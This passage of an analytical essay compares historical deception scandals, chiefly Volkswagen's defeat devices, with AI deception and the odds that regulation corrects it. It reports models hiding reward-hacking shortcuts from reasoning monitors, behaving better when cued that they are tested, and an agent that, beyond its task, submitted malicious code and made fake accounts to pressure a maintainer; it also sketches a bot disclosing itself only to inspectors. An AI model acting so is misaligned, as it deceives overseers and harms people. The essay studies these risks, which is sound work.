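at every time *t* so far, where *d* is the distance travelled. The software could afford to be wrong in one direction. If it mistook a trip to the shops for a test, the car merely ran clean for a while. The documentation called all this the "acoustic condition", which would not have alarmed anybody who came across it.

Contag and colleagues found potential defeat devices in 406 of the 926 software versions they analysed, and strong evidence that the supplier Bosch had written the code and Volkswagen had switched it on. They also found a cruder device in the Fiat 500X, which began cleaning its nitrogen oxide trap less often 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started.

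The United States had banned defeat devices long before. General Motors paid an $11 million fine over Cadillacs from the early 1990s whose engines polluted more when the air conditioning was on, because laboratories tested cars with it off. So the Volkswagen scandal didn't have to produce a new prohibition, only enforcement of the old one. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally accused the company on September 18, 2015, and announced a week later that it would screen cars for defeat devices from then on. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil claims, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. For about 590,000 American cars, that comes to

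($2.8 billion + $1.5 billion) ÷ 590,000 ≈ $7,300 per car

This excludes the company's other multi-billion-dollar settlements.

### Europe's slower correction

The EU's ban on defeat devices was practically identical to the American one, according to the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group (ICCT, 2016). But the US required manufacturers to give the EPA a list of every device that altered a car's pollution controls and justify each one. The EU left enforcement to national authorities, and once one of them had approved a model, normally nobody checked it again (DieselNet, *EU reaches agreement to strengthen vehicle type approval system*). *EU Dieselgate* (Misonne, 2019) contrasts this with competition law, under which the European Commission could itself investigate Google and fine it €4.34 billion.

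The Commission proposed a stricter system after the scandal, but national governments resisted. In 2017 ministers agreed on a version that exempted national regulators from proper checks, according to the campaign group Transport & Environment's *MEPs and Commission must stand up for citizens*. The European Parliament wanted stronger checks, and the final regulation of May 2018 includes a procedure for evaluating those regulators (European Parliament). The regulation became mandatory in September 2020. The Commission can now test cars itself and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 for each car that breaks the rules, according to the Council of the EU's *Approval and market surveillance for cars*. Manufacturers must also give access to their software protocols, and the EU now tests emissions on the road as well as in the laboratory.

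Each country must check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered the year before (Autovista24's *European Commission gains greater authority over approval of new car models* (2018)). A country with three million new registrations must therefore make at least 75 checks. Because a defeat device is part of a model's design, testing even these few cars can expose hundreds of thousands of others.

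Inspectors also have to check for more than one kind of defeat device. ICCT's *Defeat device testing in the EU* criticises British officials for concentrating, after the scandal, on finding a device that worked exactly like Volkswagen's. Software can also recognise a test from the steering wheel's position or from rear wheels that aren't turning. Some cars reduced their pollution controls whenever the air was warmer or colder than in the laboratory. ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* (2019) reports that two vehicles' emissions rose alarmingly in routine city driving and after small changes in temperature. Both vehicles were tested before the new approval rules became mandatory, so the results show how widespread the problem was but don't show that the rules failed.

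Older cars were the larger problem. Transport & Environment counted 29 million highly polluting diesels on Europe's roads and accused national regulators of refusing to investigate or recall most of them (*Signs of the EU finally losing patience over Dieselgate*). It also found, to its surprise, that Volkswagen's new cars were among the cleanest. Manufacturers eventually recalled millions of vehicles, but the European Court of Auditors said the recalls' effect on emissions was unclear.

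The 2018 enforcement powers have survived so far. Euro 7, the emissions regulation that the EU adopted in 2024, keeps them and their penalties fully applicable (EUR-Lex). But in December 2025 the Commission proposed nine amendments to simplify its vehicle rules, including one concerning Euro 7's low-temperature laboratory test. Cold weather is one of the conditions in which cars have reduced their emissions controls. The Commission's criteria allowed only changes with no negative environmental impact, but many of the suggestions came from manufacturers and their associations, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). The document also announced an evaluation of the approval rules for 2026. Culpepper's theory of quiet politics predicts that any weakening will come through technical packages like this one.

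### Why the outcomes differed

| Scandal | Cost of a rule to industry | Detecting a breach | Existing regulator | Ready remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subliminal advertising | Almost none | Easy with a copy of the film | Broadcasting regulators | A simple ban |
| Quiz shows | Low | Contestants and staff can talk | The FCC, with limited powers over programmes | A narrow ban that NBC's president had proposed |
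| Milli Vanilli | Perhaps some lost ticket sales | Hard unless the recording skips | None for concerts | Labels, which critics thought useless |
| Volkswagen | High | Possible with road tests | Strong in the US, weak in the EU | An existing ban and better testing |

Four cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, but they rule out some simple explanations. The bans on subliminal advertising and rigged quizzes suggest that a low cost helps a rule survive. It isn't enough, though, because the label bills failed even though printing a line on a concert ticket costs almost nothing. Rules can also survive when compliance is expensive, as it is with cleaner diesel engines. The United States already had a ban, a way to measure breaches and an agency that could impose ruinous penalties. Europe had nearly the same ban but no such agency, and it needed almost five years to put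 stronger enforcement in place.

Few of these advantages apply to restricting machines that pass as people. Subliminal advertising was easy to give up because it didn't seem to work, whereas undisclosed bots do work and replace paid staff. Quiz producers needed a broadcaster and contestants who were in on the secret, but anybody can rent a bot, and the furniture chain needs no accomplice outside the company.

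Lip-syncing is the closest parallel to Anna, since a recording replaces a live performance and most of the audience is still satisfied. But a concert is entertainment, while someone who takes advice from a bot that claims to be a nurse is relying on a nurse's training. People may well accept machines that take pizza orders and still object to machines that falsely claim a medical licence, so the history of lip-syncing is a poor guide to the more dangerous uses.

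Volkswagen's software cheated a test of nitrogen oxide emissions, which anyone with the right equipment can measure again. No instrument shows with the same certainty whether a voice on the phone is human. An inspector has to ring the shop and listen, and the chain could copy Volkswagen's defeat device by programming Anna to disclose being software only when the call comes from a government number or follows the inspectors' usual script. To catch this, inspectors would have to call from ordinary numbers and vary what they say, or get access to the chain's software, as the EU's 2018 rules require for cars.

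## Whether AI deception would be discovered and acted on in time

Volkswagen used software to fool regulators for years, until researchers measured its cars' emissions on the road. A deceptive AI system may not produce anything as easy to measure. Backlash can't begin until somebody discovers the deception, and a rule adopted afterward is of limited use if the worst harm has already happened.

### What people can tell by reading and listening

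In a Turing test, a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text messages. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI model at the same time, then said which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a certain kind of young person, participants chose it over the real human 73% of the time, compared with 36% without that instruction.

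The participants knew that one of the two was a machine and were trying to identify it. Someone who calls the furniture chain about a sofa has no such warning, so she will probably be worse at recognizing a machine.

Regular use of AI writing tools helps people recognize AI-generated text, at least in longer pieces. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) reported in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* that five frequent users, voting together, misjudged only one of 300 articles. People who rarely used these tools did little better than guessing. But the frequent users could take their time with a finished article, and newer models may leave fewer clues.

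Voices are harder. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid played people short recordings. Listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time, and correctly identified an AI voice as AI only about 60% of the time. Lavan and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that listeners judged 58% of cloned voices to be human, compared with 62% of real ones. If half of all callers were clones, the chance that a caller who sounded human really was human would be

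0.62 ÷ (0.62 + 0.58) ≈ 52%

Listeners did little better than chance. They also mistook 38% of the real voices for machines, so a more suspicious public will accuse more innocent people.

The best-known figure on AI music makes people look worse at detecting it than the evidence supports. Deezer's finding that 97% of people couldn't tell AI songs from human ones came from a test with three tracks, two of them made by AI. The test seems to have failed anyone who got even one track wrong, and someone guessing at random would fail such a test 87.5% of the time. In *Echoes of Humanity* (2025), Figueiredo and colleagues asked listeners to pick out the AI song from a pair. Listeners were right about 53% of the time when the songs were unrelated and about 66% when they were similar, which suggests that people can hear a difference when they have a similar song to compare.

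A deception aimed at many people is still likely to reach somebody who notices. Suppose that one caller in 1,000 recognises Anna as software. If callers' chances of noticing are independent, the chance that at least one of 5,000 callers will notice is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

For a romance bot with a single victim, the chance of detection is 0.1%. The calculation overstates the public's chance of noticing, though, because all 5,000 callers hear the same voice, and if that voice has no flaws, nobody will notice no matter how many people call.

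Most of the famous deceptions came to light by some means other than a listener recognizing a fake voice. Hackers exposed Ashley Madison's bots, the Zurich researchers themselves informed Reddit's moderators, and the fake Biden call displayed a real household's phone number. People's poor ability to recognize fake voices may therefore matter less to the discovery of a large scandal than leaks, records and mistakes do. Small deceptions seldom leave evidence that anyone investigates.

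A caller who suspects they are talking to a bot can also ask. In June 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published RealityTest, which checks whether AI systems disclose what they are when asked, in five languages and in both text and speech. AISI based the questions on how real users try to find out. A test like this can catch a bot that lies when asked, but a company that wants to hide its bot has no reason to submit it for testing.

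### When penalties produce concealment

Penalizing deception may reduce it or only make it harder to see. A small experiment at Google shows how a penalty can have the second effect without anyone intending it.

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. During training, a scoring system rewards good answers, and models often find shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task properly. In one training run, the scoring system could see the written reasoning, so a model could lose points for discussing a shortcut. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

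To see what this means for an inspector, suppose that there were 100 shortcuts at the start and that their number rose in line with the signs:

- At the start, 100 × 11.2% ≈ 11 shortcuts went unmentioned.
- At the end, 126 × 36.4% ≈ 46 did.

The problem grew, and about four times as many shortcuts were hidden, yet an inspector who read only the reasoning would think it had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run where the scoring system couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. But this was a small run, not part of any model that Google released. A model doesn't need to plan a deception for this to happen, because the training favours whatever escapes the penalty.

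Companies do plan, and they face a similar incentive. Hiding Anna earns the furniture chain $100,000 a year, so at a 10% yearly chance of exposure, honesty pays if the loss would exceed $1 million. If a new law frightens the chain into hiding Anna more carefully, and the chance of exposure falls to 2%, the loss has to exceed

$100,000 ÷ 0.02 = $5 million

A larger fine can fail if it encourages concealment more than honesty. Inspections that keep the chance of exposure high would help, and reduced penalties for companies that report themselves might too.

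AI systems may also become harder to inspect. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew partly on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight of AI might change. A December 2026 follow-up from the same institute, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, reported that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model were weakening, some faster than expected. It also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored, according to a Chinese news story, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

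A model may behave better when it detects signs of a test, which would mislead inspectors. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a setting that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated 34% of the time. When peralice added a line saying the setting was part of a benchmark of its behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the line may have reminded the model to behave well rather than prompted it to perform for evaluators. Either way, the 7% rate is a poor guide to how the model behaves without that line.

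Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran. An AI model can learn during training to behave differently when tested, without anyone programming it to, so investigators may find no incriminating code.

AI systems still conceal misbehavior imperfectly. AI agents that hacked other companies in 2026 left plenty of evidence in their written reasoning and in computer logs, according to Rein's *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (2026). But someone has to look for that evidence. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' tests that summer and found three incidents in which a model had broken into outside systems. In August, it found a fourth among records the first search had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) dates that incident to January. The company then widened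 the search to roughly 481 million records and found no others as serious.

A company with complete records and a strong reason to search them took about seven months to find one incident. Anna's customers have no records, and the chain has no reason to share its own.

### Years for rules and months for AI

Discovery only starts the clock. In the cases whose outcomes are known, the fastest official response took 18 days, when the FCC applied the existing robocall law to cloned voices. New rules took much longer:

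- California's bot law took effect about two years and eight months after the 2016 election, and there is still no known prosecution under it.
- The GDPR took effect almost five years after the Snowden leaks.
- Europe's stronger checks on cars became mandatory five years after the Volkswagen scandal broke.
- The federal ban on selling fake followers came more than six and a half years after the exposure of Devumi.

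AI changes much faster than a five-year legislative process. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the leading AI models scored under 1%. Eight months later, in November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. A law passed that month after a five-year process would have been a response to a scandal in November 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT.

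This comparison shows that the systems that cause a scandal may have little in common with those in use by the time a rule takes effect. It can't show how much more deceptive machines became in 2026, because a reasoning test doesn't measure deception. Even expert observations go out of date quickly. peralice published an article about models that kept cheating when it was obvious they were being tested, and a model that behaved differently came out four days later.

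The speed of AI development matters less if a rule describes the deception rather than the tool, because legislators can often foresee the deception even though they can't foresee the next technology. The 1991 robocall law's ban on an "artificial" voice was broad enough to cover AI voice clones more than 30 years later. But the law defined an autodialer as a particular kind of equipment, and companies escaped that definition by using another kind. The federal rule on fake reviews applies whether a person or software wrote them, so it should also remain applicable as technology changes.

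Some organisations respond faster than governments. In July 2026, AISI was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model went beyond its task. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and, without anyone's instruction, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

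AISI published an account on August 4 and paused its riskiest tests. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and resumed most of its work by October 1. Two months is impressive, but AISI was correcting its own procedures and didn't need anyone else's vote. It also wanted to find the fault, unlike a company that profits from a deception. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that AI companies also moved quickly to lock down their systems after that summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect a loss of control still lags behind what AI can do.

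### Several likely steps, one unlikely result

Seven steps lead from a deception to a lasting correction. The table gives an invented probability for each step, assuming the earlier steps have succeeded. In this example, half of the deceptions are easy to expose, like a fake call to thousands of voters, and half are hard, like a romance bot that deceives one victim at a time.

| Step | Easy to expose | Hard to expose | Average |
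|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody discovers the deception | 95% | 45% | 70% |
| The discovery makes people angry | 98% | 82% | 90% |
| Anger raises demand for rules | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| An authority adopts a rule | 85% | 35% | 60% |
| The rule survives | 95% | 75% | 85% |
| Somebody enforces it | 85% | 45% | 65% |
| The deceivers change what they do | 90% | 60% | 75% |

Every average is above 50%. If you multiply them, you get

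0.70 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.75 ≈ 12.5%

On this calculation, only one deception in eight leads to a lasting correction. But the calculation is wrong, because it treats the steps as independent. A deception that is easy to expose also does better at every later step. Multiplying down each column separately gives about 55% for the easy cases and 1.7% for the hard ones, so the true overall figure is

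(55% + 1.7%) ÷ 2 ≈ 28%

This is more than twice the first answer. Deceptions that were easy to expose are overrepresented in the later steps, where they account for about 92% of the surviving rules. The chance that somebody enforces a surviving rule is therefore about 82%, not 65%.

Forecasters do sometimes underestimate an outcome by treating the hurdles to it as independent. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican presidential nomination, and suggested that a 50% chance at each would leave Trump with about a 2% chance of winning it. Trump went on to win the nomination. A candidate who clears the first hurdles has shown strengths that help with the rest, and a scandal that clears its first hurdles may also be more likely to clear later ones.

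A defender of the self-correction argument can take some comfort from this, but 97% of the corrections in the example come from deceptions that were easy to expose. If better concealment made nine deceptions in ten hard to expose, the overall figure would fall to

0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 1.7% ≈ 7%

Nothing about the public, the legislature or the courts would have changed.

Changes that help a bill pass can also make it less likely to change behaviour. The amendments that eased the passage of California's bot law, for example, also removed much of its force. In such cases, multiplying the average probabilities of the two steps overstates the chance that a bill achieves both. Suppose that half of all bills are strict, with a 40% chance of passing and a 90% chance of changing behaviour if they pass. The other half are weak, with an 80% chance of passing and a 20% chance of changing behaviour if they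 pass. Multiplying the averages gives 60% × 55% = 33%, but the actual chance that a bill passes and changes behaviour is (36% + 16%) ÷ 2 = 26%.

Delay lowers the overall probability further. If a correction takes five years, and each year brings a 10% chance of harm that no rule can undo, the chance of avoiding such harm for all five years is 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%, which reduces the overall 28% to about 17%. These numbers are all made up, so they can't be used as a forecast, but the calculation suggests that the share of deceptions that are easy to expose matters more than any single political step.

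### The debate over warning shots

Some people in AI safety hope for a warning shot, an alarming AI incident short of catastrophe, because they think nothing else will make governments act.

Nate Soares thinks governments would probably fail to act on a warning about AI. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards advanced AI as extremely dangerous. He points out that COVID-19 killed millions of people and should have made it easy to restrict gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more infectious or deadly to study them. Few people profit from such research, and governments often fund it. Yet well after the pandemic began, Soares saw almost no progress towards a ban. AI has a huge industry behind it and its danger is harder to explain, so he expects governments to do worse.

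Critics replied that one failure proves little, since governments can be incompetent at one task and competent at another. They prepared well for the Y2K bug, track dangerous asteroids, and helped secure Soviet nuclear weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed. The evidence on Soares's own example has also changed. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready. This is a restriction, but it came more than five years after the pandemic began and applies only to US government funding.

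Soares's side has a good answer. Its argument works even if governments have an average record, because controlling advanced AI may be harder than anything they have managed before. This is convincing about superintelligent machines but less so about bots that pose as people, because a disclosure rule is well within a normal government's abilities.

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, objects on different grounds. She finds it callous to hope for a disaster, and thinks the public won't recognise a warning unless it already understands the danger. In her example, an AI system kills several thousand patients in intensive care. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, and by the time investigators find the true cause, most people have settled on an explanation or lost interest. Elmore also points out that people once expected a machine passing the Turing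 test to be momentous. When it happened, experts argued about whether it was a proper test, and the public got used to machines that talk.

Her own history is her strongest evidence against pure pessimism. ChatGPT alarmed her so much that within months she left her job in another field and started campaigning. She thinks she reacted this way because she had already spent years thinking about language and computers, and she wants campaigners to prepare the public in a similar way.

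Other people in the field accept most of this but still see warning shots as an opportunity. Early writers on AI risk often assumed that a dangerous system would seem harmless until it was too late to stop it. Today's systems are very good at some tasks and poor at others, so partial and visible failures look more likely. People who hold this view want to draft laws now, agree in advance on what would count as a warning, and build relationships with officials before they need them. This approach fits Kingdon's account of policy windows and the history of the GDPR.

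Elmore could reply that this is the same hard work she recommends, with or without a disaster. The advocates of preparation answer that someone who expects short windows will keep some proposals in reserve and avoid losing credibility on claims that sound absurd today. They also admit that people waiting for a warning may exaggerate weak evidence, and that a few false alarms could make the public less willing to believe a real one.

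Others think governments could act without a disaster. They argue that politicians usually wait for an outcry because their own lives aren't at risk, but advanced AI could kill them too. Governments took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had exploded one. The spread of state laws on election deepfakes offers some support, since legislators acted against a deception that could unseat them. Sceptics reply that most people need to feel a danger before they act on it, and an argument about the future rarely makes them feel it.

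A historical review of nuclear accidents, the ozone layer and pandemics tried to settle when such events lead to international agreements. It names five conditions:

1. A trusted institution with the right expertise already exists.
2. The cause is clear.
3. The harm crosses borders.
4. Governments' political interests point the same way.
5. A workable solution is ready.

The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 frightened Americans but harmed no other country, and no treaty followed. Chernobyl spread radioactive fallout across Europe in 1986, and within five months the International Atomic Energy Agency produced two binding conventions. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding plan. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 helped bring about a treaty in 1987, but scientists had raised the alarm in 1974, and by the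 1980s the chemical company DuPont had profitable substitutes to sell. COVID-19 led to a treaty only after more than three years of negotiation. The United States is not part of it, and it has no direct power of enforcement.

The review covers only a few well-known events and describes its conclusions as a rough map. The conditions also overlap, because governments find it easier to agree when a solution is cheap. Someone who hopes for a warning shot could argue that Three Mile Island was useful even though it produced no treaty. The American nuclear industry responded by setting up a body to inspect its own plants, and after Chernobyl that body became the model for an international one.

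Deceptive AI does badly on the second condition, because a successful deception hides who was responsible. The research on AI incidents found some evidence that people react more strongly when they don't know whom to blame, so an unattributed deception may increase domestic anger but make international agreement harder. AISI could explain what Mythos 5 had done because it had set the task and kept the records. If a stranger had run the same model against the same project, the maintainer would have seen only unfamiliar accounts urging him to accept a piece of code.
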